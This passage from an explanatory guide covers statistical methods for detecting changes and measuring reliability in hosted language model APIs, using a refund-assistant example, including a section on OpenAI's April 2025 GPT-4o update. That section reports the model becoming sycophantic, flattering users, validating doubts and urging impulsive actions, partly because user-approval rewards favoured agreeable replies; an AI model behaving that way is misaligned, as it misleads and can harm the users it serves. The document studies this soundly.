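The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real drop of this size. The team needs about 88,000 graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it. At 5,000 requests a day, clerks would have to grade every decision for almost 18 days in each period, but Anthropic's corruption fault affected its Opus models for only three or four days.

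The drop is squared in the formula, so detecting a fault that hit 10% of requests would take only around 1,000 answers on each side. If the team could pick out the affected requests, about 20 on each side would reveal the fall from 90% to 50%. It can't see which server handled a request, but it can split its results by cloud platform, hour, prompt length or the model version named in the response. Each extra split adds another chance of a false alarm.

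### Testing for change with fixed probes

Much of the difficulty comes from needing graded answers. A team that only wants to know whether the model has changed can compare new outputs with earlier ones without grading them.

1. Choose a few probe prompts and never edit them.
2. Send each one many times and store the outputs as a reference sample. Spread the requests over several days and times of day, because the load on the server can alter the outputs.
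3. Send the same probes again at regular intervals, with the same settings.
4. Calculate one number for the difference between the new outputs and the reference.
5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Suppose the provider reports log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, and the probe is the headphones request. In this example with invented values, the four reference values for Approve are −0.60, −0.58, −0.61 and −0.59, and the four new ones are −0.66, −0.64, −0.67 and −0.65. The two averages differ by 0.06.

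If nothing had changed, the labels "reference" and "new" would be arbitrary, and any split of the eight numbers into two groups of four would be as likely as the real one. Of the 70 possible splits, only the real one and the same split with its labels swapped give a difference of 0.06, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. That is below 5%, so the result counts as a change. With larger samples there are too many splits to list, so software tries a random selection of them.

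Repeated testing produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 a year even if the model never changed. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so a team testing daily for a year would react only to p-values below about 0.014%. The team would need at least nine samples on each side to get a p-value that low, so four would never be enough.

A team monitoring the model can also wait until a difference has lasted several days before concluding that the model has changed. This works only if the reference sample is large, because a small one may be unrepresentative by chance, and every later sample would then look different from it.

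### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a formal test for hosted language models. For any two replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then averages the counts over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the new sample, and pairs that take one reply from each:

$$\text{distance}=\bar m_{\text{ref}}+\bar m_{\text{new}}-2\,\bar m_{\text{cross}}$$

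In an invented example, replies match at 20 positions within the reference sample, 22 within the new sample and 18 across the two, so the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. If the model has not changed, the distance should be close to 0.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in the text. It almost always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

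Gao and colleagues then checked 31 hosted versions of Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model were about as far from those of the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Liang, a co-author of the paper, also co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed, and the paper discloses this connection.

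A later evaluation, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), was less favourable. On a smaller model, the test's power to detect quantization stayed below 20%. Copies of the same model could also appear very different when they ran on different inference software. The refund shop can avoid that problem by taking its reference sample from the same provider at an earlier date, but an update to the provider's software could then trigger the alarm.

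### Cheaper tests based on token probabilities

A reply shows which tokens the model picked but not how likely the alternatives were. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses those probabilities as well. Its method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. It repeats this for two sets of requests, averages each candidate's log probability within each set, takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and applies a permutation test like the one above.

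Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues compared it with two other methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The AUC in the table is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
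| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The test by Gao and colleagues scored low partly because many of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of extra training. The margins of error for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clear advantage of log probability tracking is that it costs less.

The team also monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per model per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 models. To limit false alarms, the team flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. Even so, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. The team named four providers it had contacted, of which two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

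Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* detects changes without them, using prompts for which the top two output tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, rounding differences between requests can make the model return either token. After even a slight change to the weights, one token usually becomes more likely and the other stops appearing.

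The method finds such prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one on 78% of 131 hosted models. With two equally likely tokens, $n$ new draws all show the same one with probability $2\times(1/2)^n$, which is 25% for three draws and 0.2% for ten, so an alarm that went off whenever a token was missing would be unreliable with one prompt and three draws. The method averages over five prompts, and in live monitoring it counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

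With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the test by Gao and colleagues at the same cost. Over 23 days it flagged eight changes among 53 hosted models, including Together AI's replacement of Mistral 7B. The public changelog confirms that replacement, which makes it stronger evidence than an unexplained shift.

Some leading models no longer accept a temperature of 0, and the near-tie test becomes less selective at higher temperatures. If the shop's provider also withholds log probabilities, the shop may have to compare ordinary replies and pay for more of them. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise an odd probe such as "x" and send it to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore favours prompts that look like normal traffic, and the shop could use old refund requests.

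### A change is not necessarily harm

These tests show that outputs have changed, but not that they have become worse. In the invented example above, the probability of Approve fell from about 55% to 52%. At temperature 0, the assistant would still approve the refund as long as Approve remained the most likely word. One of the 37 suspected changes probably only changed how tokens appear as text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

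Gao and colleagues checked how well their distance predicted differences in accuracy on programming problems. The relationship was moderate, with the distance accounting for about 39% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.392$). In one comparison, the distance was large even though both versions got fewer than 10% of the problems right, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. After an alarm, the shop still has to run its 200 old requests with known answers to find out whether decisions got worse.

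Probes can also miss a harmful change. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, there is a 79% chance that 24 hourly probes will all miss it, and one odd reply among 24 would barely move the average. Sticky routing could keep all the probes on healthy servers while some customers got only bad replies. A short probe wouldn't have triggered the 2026 bug in Claude Code, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

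### Service errors recorded as model behaviour

Erdem ran four models 100 times each on the same multi-step task. During the Claude Sonnet 4 runs, Anthropic's service ran short of capacity, and 91 of the 1,135 calls returned an overload error, cutting short 39 of the 100 runs. Erdem's software didn't retry those calls and logged them as refusals, so an early draft of the paper reported that Claude had refused 42% of the time. In the full logs, all 91 entries contained the same overload message, and none was a refusal by the model.

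An audit of the code also found that the software never sent a temperature setting to Anthropic. Erdem had intended a temperature of 0.3 for every model, but Claude ran at the default of 1.0, so its consistency can't be fairly compared with that of the other models.

The refund shop could make the same kind of mistake if its software escalated every request that got no valid reply. During an outage, the assistant would seem to have become more cautious.

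Error codes help separate these cases, but they can mislead. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 its service wrongly rejected requests from its coding tool Codex with code 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many requests. OpenAI (2026) also reports about half an hour of errors on 4 March that affected some models more than others. Anyone comparing models during that time could have ranked them partly by how badly the outage affected each one. Filters can also return errors. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's warning that API requests will return the code "cyber_policy" if its systems suspend access over suspicious activity.

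The shop should therefore store the error code and the number of retries separately from the decision, and report failed calls separately from wrong answers. Suppose 80 of 1,000 requests fail and the assistant decides 828 of the other 920 correctly (invented numbers). Its accuracy is 90% on the requests it answered, but 82.8% of all requests got a correct decision. The 90% may also overstate the assistant's accuracy if long, difficult requests time out more often than easy ones.

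## Telling the sources of variation apart

A refund assistant's score depends on which requests it gets, how they are worded in the prompt, and chance variation between runs. A team can measure all three effects in one experiment by running every request with every wording several times, which statisticians call a crossed design.

### Cases, wordings and repeats in one experiment

Suppose the team takes $n$ cases, writes $m$ equivalent wordings and sends each combination $r$ times. A reliable clerk grades every reply from 0 to 100. The total variation in the grades then has four parts, called variance components, each from a different source.

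| Component | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Case | Some requests are harder than others |
| Wording | One wording raises or lowers scores on all cases |
| Case-by-wording | A wording helps some cases and hurts others |
| Run | The identical request gets different replies |

The average over all the replies has this variance:

$$\text{Var(mean)}=\frac{V_{\text{case}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{wording}}}{m}+\frac{V_{\text{case-by-wording}}}{nm}+\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{nmr}$$

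Averaging reduces a source's contribution to the variance only when the average includes more independent draws of that source. With a single wording, every reply shares the same wording effect, so more cases or repeats can't average it out. Run variance is divided by the total number of replies, the largest divisor, because every reply is a new run.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the average over all possible cases, wordings and runs. The next table uses invented standard deviations of 35 points for cases, 4 for wordings and 30 for runs, and omits the case-by-wording term.

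| Design | Replies | Case term | Wording term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cases, 1 wording, 1 run | 400 | 3.06 | 16 | 2.25 | 4.6 |
| 400 cases, 1 wording, 10 runs | 4,000 | 3.06 | 16 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 4,000 cases, 1 wording, 1 run | 4,000 | 0.31 | 16 | 0.23 | 4.1 |
| 400 cases, 10 wordings, 1 run | 4,000 | 3.06 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| 400 cases, each with one of 10 wordings | 400 | 3.06 | 1.6 | 2.25 | 2.6 |

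Ten repeats take ten times as many runs and barely reduce the standard error. Ten wordings take the same number of runs as ten repeats but halve the standard error, even though wording has by far the smallest standard deviation of the three sources. In the last row, the team randomly assigns 40 cases to each of the ten wordings and gets most of that benefit with the original number of runs. Because this design isn't crossed, it can't separate the case-by-wording effect from run variation.

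Ignoring variation from wording would give a standard error of 2.3 for the first row, half the true figure. Messing found similar gaps in real applications, with conventional standard errors 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. More data made the problem worse. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, because they had narrowed around the average for one prompt and one judge.

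### Estimating the components from a pilot

Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so Messing recommends a small crossed pilot. Suppose the shop uses 30 cases, five wordings and two repeats, which gives 300 replies.

The run component is the easiest to estimate. The team calculates the variance between the two repeats of each combination and averages the results. For wording, it compares the five wordings' average scores. Case difficulty cancels because every wording has the same 30 cases, but run variation doesn't. Each average covers 60 replies, so a run variance of 900 adds 900/60 = 15 to the variance of these averages. If the true wording variance is 16, the team should see about 31 and has to subtract 15. Otherwise, it would attribute to wording nearly twice the variance that wording causes.

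Five wordings are also too few to estimate the wording standard deviation precisely. With an observed variance of 31, a rough 95% interval runs from 0 to about 15 points. Twenty wordings would narrow it to between 2 and 7 points.

The subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate, which analysts usually set to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did in a study of automated essay scoring. That study had 14,400 scores but no repeats, so its highest-order interaction remained mixed with pure error.

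In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for 2.7%. Sending each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a strategy guided by a pilot, on the same budget. The guided strategy was to add questions until all 200 were in use, then add wordings, which eventually reduced the error to about half that of using one wording.

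The 2.7% share for wording depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which didn't ask the model to answer with a letter. Many replies to it were cut off before giving one. Including it and scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

The shares of variance also differ between measures of the same task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.6% of the variance in the originality of ideas to repeated runs of the same model, but 33.7% of the variance in fluency, the number of ideas. A refund team should therefore estimate variance components from its own system, separately for tone and decisions.

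### When wording is part of the product

The shop uses one system prompt for every customer. If the team wants to know how well the assistant works with that prompt, the prompt's effect is part of the performance being measured. The team should then leave the wording term out of the standard error, which lowers it from 4.6 to 2.3 in the first design. The 4.6 is the right figure when the team is choosing a model before writing the final prompt, because the result then has to hold for other reasonable prompts too.

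Each customer phrases a request in their own way, so a random sample of 400 logged requests contains 400 phrasings. Averaging over them also divides the wording variance by 400, so it almost disappears. But if an employee writes all 400 test messages in the same tidy style, testing more of them won't show how the assistant copes with the way customers write.

Messing treats cases and wordings as random samples but treats model and temperature as fixed because people choose them deliberately. A team that cares only about benchmark accuracy can also treat the cases as fixed. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

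A ranking can depend on which sources of variation its error bars include. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, bases its error bars only on reruns of the same tasks. Those error bars do not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between the programs that connect the models to their tools, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

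### Repeats, altered inputs and temperature in one study

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, January 2026) compared three kinds of change in one experiment. It tested two small and now old models, GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. Each model received prompts such as requests for a summary or gardening advice, 20 or 30 times per prompt. Some runs repeated the prompt exactly and others used synonyms or rephrased it, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

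The first two columns of results show the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. The last two show the average word overlap between pairs of replies, where 1 means the same set of words.

| Temperature and input | Distinct texts, GPT-4o-mini | Distinct texts, Llama | Overlap, GPT-4o-mini | Overlap, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, exact repeats | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0, altered | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
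| 0.7, exact repeats | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.7, altered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

At temperature 0, rewording the input more than doubled the number of distinct replies. At 0.7, almost every reply was already unique, so this count could not show an effect of wording. Word overlap could still fall, but rewording lowered it by only 0.07 or 0.08, compared with 0.18 to 0.26 at temperature 0. Raising the temperature had a larger effect on both measures than rewording did.

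GPT-4o-mini's 0.24 corresponds to about five to seven distinct texts in 20 to 30 runs. Nicholson reads it as meaning that the model gave different outputs about a quarter of the time. That isn't quite right, because with seven distinct texts in 30 runs, two randomly chosen runs could differ anywhere from 37% to 89% of the time, depending on how common each text was. The paper reports fixed seeds, yet nearly every Llama reply at 0.7 was new, so the random draws probably didn't restart with each run.

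The study measured text and didn't check whether any reply was correct. Its results can be used to rank influences on the text of these two models, but not to estimate the variance components of a decision.

### False differences between releases

Suppose the shop switches to a new version of the assistant and compares 200 graded decisions from before the switch with 200 from after it. The two versions are in fact identical, and both succeed 80% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for two separate samples, which here is

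$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}=0.04$$

or 4 points. A gap of 5 points is only 1.25 standard errors, and chance produces one at least that large about one time in five. Half of these false gaps would look like improvements, and the team might celebrate them. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, makes the same point about published results: a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models.

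#### The same cases for both versions

Running both versions on the same 200 cases removes the chance that one of them gets an easier set. In this paired comparison, the team calculates the difference on each case and then averages the differences. Miller gives the variance as

$$\text{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\frac{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

When both versions tend to succeed on the same cases, the covariance is positive and lowers the variance of the measured difference, by an amount that depends on the assistant. If both versions always got the same 160 cases right, the measured difference would be exactly zero. If each had an 80% chance of success on every case, pairing would leave the standard error at 4 points.

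Wang (2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang's rule of thumb is that, when each case is run once, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For the shop, that is 2.8 points. If two models were equally good, a gap of 5 points or more would appear in fewer than one comparison in ten.

Averaging several runs of each case helps further. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them.

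| Comparison | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| Separate cases, one run | 11 points |
| Separate cases, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Same cases, one run | 8 points |
| Same cases, averaged runs | 2 to 4 points |

The earlier result that repeats are a poor use of budget applies to single scores, where case difficulty is usually a large part of the variance and repeats can't reduce it. Pairing removes the difficulty that both versions share, and Wang found that run variation is usually most of what remains. A team should therefore spend its budget on cases to learn how good the assistant is, and consider more repeats to learn whether one version beats another. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for grades of tone or helpfulness.

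Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeating runs. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of being right at temperature 1 varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question is always right or always wrong. The variance between runs falls to zero, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, show the same pattern. Most of the variation was between questions at temperature 0.2 and between runs at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

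#### Cases that belong together

All these formulas assume that cases are independent. Miller brought clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, into language model evaluation for tests where they aren't. The method groups related cases and adds a term for how far their scores rise and fall together:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

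Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on case $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

The shop would have this problem if it made 200 test messages by rephrasing 20 real requests ten times each. In the worst case, all ten versions of a request succeed or fail together, so the team has only 20 independent results. The standard error of an 80% score is then 8.9 points, rather than the 2.8 points given by the ordinary formula. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

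The same paper compares two samples from the same model, where every difference must be noise, and any team can copy this check. The gap between two runs of the shop's old version on the test set gives a rough estimate of the noise floor, and several such pairs give a better one. Rao and colleagues report that people who monitor AI systems want "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. A noise floor measured on the shop's own cases is a sensible starting point for setting one.

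#### One statistical model for the whole test

Pairing and clustering are special cases of the mixed model, which estimates the effects of deliberate choices and random samples together. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) treats the language model as the deliberate choice and the questions as the random sample. He shows that this mixed model reproduces Miller's results for two language models and extends them to any number.

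NIST's February 2026 publication recommends a version suited to right-or-wrong answers, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple form, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly follows

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i-d_j$$

where $a_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ the question's difficulty. The logarithm keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100%, which a plain sum of effects can't guarantee.

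NIST tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to ordinary averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies between questions, though NIST notes that the approach includes some ways to check them.

The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. On GPQA Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. A refund request that every version gets wrong might be hard, or the clerk might have recorded the wrong answer, so someone should read it. A shop with two versions will get less from this than NIST did, because results from 22 models give a much better estimate of a question's difficulty than results from two.

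#### Looking at the dashboard every day

Checking a dashboard repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, as running daily probes does, but by less because each check reuses the earlier cases. Suppose a dashboard compares two identical versions, adds new cases every day, and shows a warning when the difference reaches the 5% significance level. A team that checks once, at the end, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it checks ten times at even intervals and acts on the first warning, the chance is about 19%, and with 20 checks it's about 25%. Ten separate tests on fresh data would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

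The simplest remedy is to decide in advance how many cases to collect and to judge the result only after collecting them all. A team that wants the option to stop early can use a stricter significance level each time it checks the results. For ten evenly spaced checks, a level of about 1% at each check keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%.

Comparing many versions at once creates a similar problem. Mandujano Reyes scored six open models on 1,497 shared questions, which gives 15 pairs of models to compare, and concluded that claims about rankings require comparing scores question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

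### What live logs cannot separate

Each live request usually arrives only once, so even with thousands of cases the team sees only the total variance. For example, one assistant might have standard deviations of 35 points for cases, 4 for wording and 30 for runs, while another has 46, 4 and 3. The first varies far more from run to run, but both have a total standard deviation of 46.3, and a longer log would only measure that total more precisely. Comparing dates doesn't separate the sources either, because the requests change too.

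#### Replaying logged requests

If the team stored the full content of its logged requests, it can create the missing repeats by resending a random sample of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it replays 300 requests twice each, using the original system prompt, order record and date. The clerk's grade differs between the two replays for 36 requests, or 12%. A request's chance of getting two different grades is twice its run variance, so the average run variance is 0.06. With 80% of replies correct, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the other 0.10 comes from the requests and their wording. To separate the effect of the requests from that of their wording, the team would also have to send reworded versions of the same requests.

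Replay also allows a paired comparison before a release, with the old and new versions answering the same real requests. OpenAI does this on a large scale by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the candidate model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For one kind of misbehaviour, the method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2.

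To find out why the forecasts were off, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the source of the conversations were the same as in production, so a difference in rates suggested a problem with the replay setup. The setup accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

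The shop can run the same check by comparing its replays with the logged replies. If two replays differ on 12% of requests but a replay differs from the logged reply on 20%, repetition alone doesn't explain the gap. The provider may have changed the model, or the replayed request may differ from the original.

Tools are the most likely cause. If the assistant looks up the order during a replay, today's record may show that the shop has already paid the refund, and the assistant will correctly refuse to pay it twice. The team can avoid this by giving the assistant the recorded result of the original lookup, but only while it makes the same lookups. If the assistant requests the carrier's tracking page and the original run never did, the log contains no result for that request, and the team has to simulate one.

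## Why the right answer is unknown at the time, and what indirect signals show

The refund shop can replay old requests to measure how often its assistant changes a decision. To find out which decision was right, the shop needs ground truth, which it doesn't have for most live requests when the assistant replies.

### Four reasons the answer is missing

| Reason | At the refund shop |
|---|---|
| It arrives late | The carrier confirms three weeks later that it took the parcel to the wrong address |
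| It costs expert time | A clerk needs ten minutes to check a decision, so 5,000 decisions a day would take over 800 hours |
| People dispute it | The policy excludes "used" goods, and two clerks disagree about headphones that a customer tried on once |
| The decision prevents the outcome | The assistant denies a refund, so the headphones never come back for inspection |

The shop can wait for late answers and pay a clerk to check a sample of decisions, but neither settles a dispute about the right answer. If the shop grades the assistant against one clerk's answers, the score partly reflects that clerk's reading of the policy. Having two clerks decide the same cases independently at least shows how often they disagree.

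Prevented outcomes are the hardest to deal with because evidence is missing after only one of the two decisions. If a shop approves a return, the warehouse can compare the goods with the customer's description, but if it denies the return, the customer usually keeps the goods and the shop can't check the description.

Suppose the assistant approves 800 of 1,000 requests and denies 200. Inspections show that 40 of the approvals were wrong. Twenty of the denied customers appeal, and a clerk finds that ten of them deserved a refund. Nobody has checked the other 180 denials. If all 180 were right, the assistant's accuracy is 95%, and if all were wrong, it is 77%. The success rate of the appeals doesn't narrow this range much, because customers with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

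Checking a random sample reduces the uncertainty. If a clerk reviews a random 60 of the 180 unchecked denials and finds nine wrong, the best estimate is 27 wrong denials among the 180 and an overall accuracy of about 92%. This works for questions the clerk can answer from the record, such as how many days had passed since delivery. The record can't show whether a customer who claimed the headphones were unopened would have sent back an unopened box. To learn that, the shop would have to approve a small random share of the requests it normally denies and accept the cost of those refunds.

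### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, lists missing ground truth among the barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works as intended. It quotes Dolin and colleagues, who write that correct labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop attendees reported the same problem and added that some measurements need long-term tracking. The report doesn't discuss outcomes that a system's own decision prevents.

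The report also treats variability between runs as a barrier to every kind of monitoring. One attendee complained that recording the resulting uncertainty is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

The evidence comes from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. These add up to 216, although the report also gives the figure as "over 250". The organisers worked from notes, not recordings, and two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments and excerpts from the papers into themes. This method works for listing what practitioners find difficult, but it can't measure how often ground truth is missing or how much variability a team should expect.

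### Users' reactions as a substitute

A proxy is a signal that a team uses in place of ground truth. Users supply several proxies without being asked, but each can have causes other than a wrong answer.

| Reaction | Possible cause when the answer was wrong | Possible cause when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The customer spots the mistake | The customer dislikes a correct denial |
| Retry | The customer explains the case again | The customer hopes for a different decision |
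| Edit, where staff review drafts | A clerk corrects a date | A clerk prefers a warmer tone |
| Complaint | The shop owes the customer money | The courier was late |

Most users give no feedback. One attendee quoted by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy. The report also cites Dai and colleagues, who note that people may not report a problem if doing so takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

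Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 answers and users can flag any answer they think is wrong. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Answers | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Right | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.95% | 95 |

Almost half the flags are mistaken, and 950 of the 1,000 wrong answers get no flag. Treating the flag rate as the error rate would underestimate the assistant's error rate by a factor of about ten.

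Flags are still useful for finding examples of errors. A clerk who reads the 95 flagged answers will find 50 wrong ones, while 95 answers picked at random would contain about ten. Problems arise when a team uses the flag rate to track quality.

| What changes | Wrong answers | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 95 |
| The team enlarges the flag button, and users flag twice as often | 1,000 | 190 |
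| Errors double | 2,000 | 140 |
| Errors double, and users flag a third less often because the button no longer interests them | 2,000 | 93 |

In the second row, the number of flags doubles although the answers are as good as before. In the last row, twice as many answers are wrong, but the number of flags barely changes.

A team might hope to work backwards from the flag rate. If $e$ is the error rate, $s$ the share of wrong answers that users flag and $f$ the share of right answers they flag, then

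$$\text{flag rate}=es+(1-e)f \qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{\text{flag rate}-f}{s-f}$$

With $s$ at 5% and $f$ at 0.5%, a flag rate of 0.95% gives the correct error rate of 10%. But if the team believed $f$ was 0.2%, it would calculate an error rate of 15.6%, and if it believed $f$ was 0.8%, it would calculate 3.6%. To measure $s$ and $f$ accurately, someone has to check a random sample of answers, and that sample gives the error rate directly.

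Customers also flag mostly one kind of error, wrong denials, because a customer who wrongly gets a refund has no reason to complain. Suppose the 1,000 wrong answers consist of 600 wrong denials and 400 wrong approvals, and only denied customers press the button. The 50 correct flags are then one in 12 of the wrong denials, and the 45 mistaken flags are 2% of the 2,250 right denials.

The team then releases a more lenient version. Wrong denials fall to 200, but wrong approvals rise to 1,000, so right denials fall to 1,650. Users now send about 17 correct flags and 33 mistaken ones. The team takes the drop in total flags from 95 to 50 as a sign that customers are happier, although wrong decisions have risen from 1,000 to 1,200.

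### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar experience on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

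| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | These users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against its testers' vague unease, and it released the model. By Sunday 27 April, the company clearly saw that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

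OpenAI used user feedback both to train the update and to test it before release. In training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. The trial before release then judged the model partly by thumbs ratings and users' preferences. A trial that relies on the same kind of approval as the training is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

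This could be called an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people try to control it. Several attendees at the NIST workshops raised the law as a problem for monitoring.

OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. The company gives no ratings or test scores, and says only that the separate changes "may have played a part". In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User feedback was still useful, as it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it discovered the problem. A few days of reactions from all users, read by people looking for trouble, revealed something that the averages from a small trial had not.

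The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over qualitative warnings even when the metrics are good. The refund shop would do the same by delaying a release when a clerk worries that it approves refunds too leniently, even if it draws fewer complaints.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A team can also look for warning signs in the model's own output, most simply by sending the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The answers are easy to compare for the refund decision, where only the first word counts, but harder to compare in free text, where replies often express the same meaning in different words.

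*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step method for detecting confabulations, its term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, when asked about the target of a cancer drug, a model might name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten, at temperature 1.
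2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

If $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

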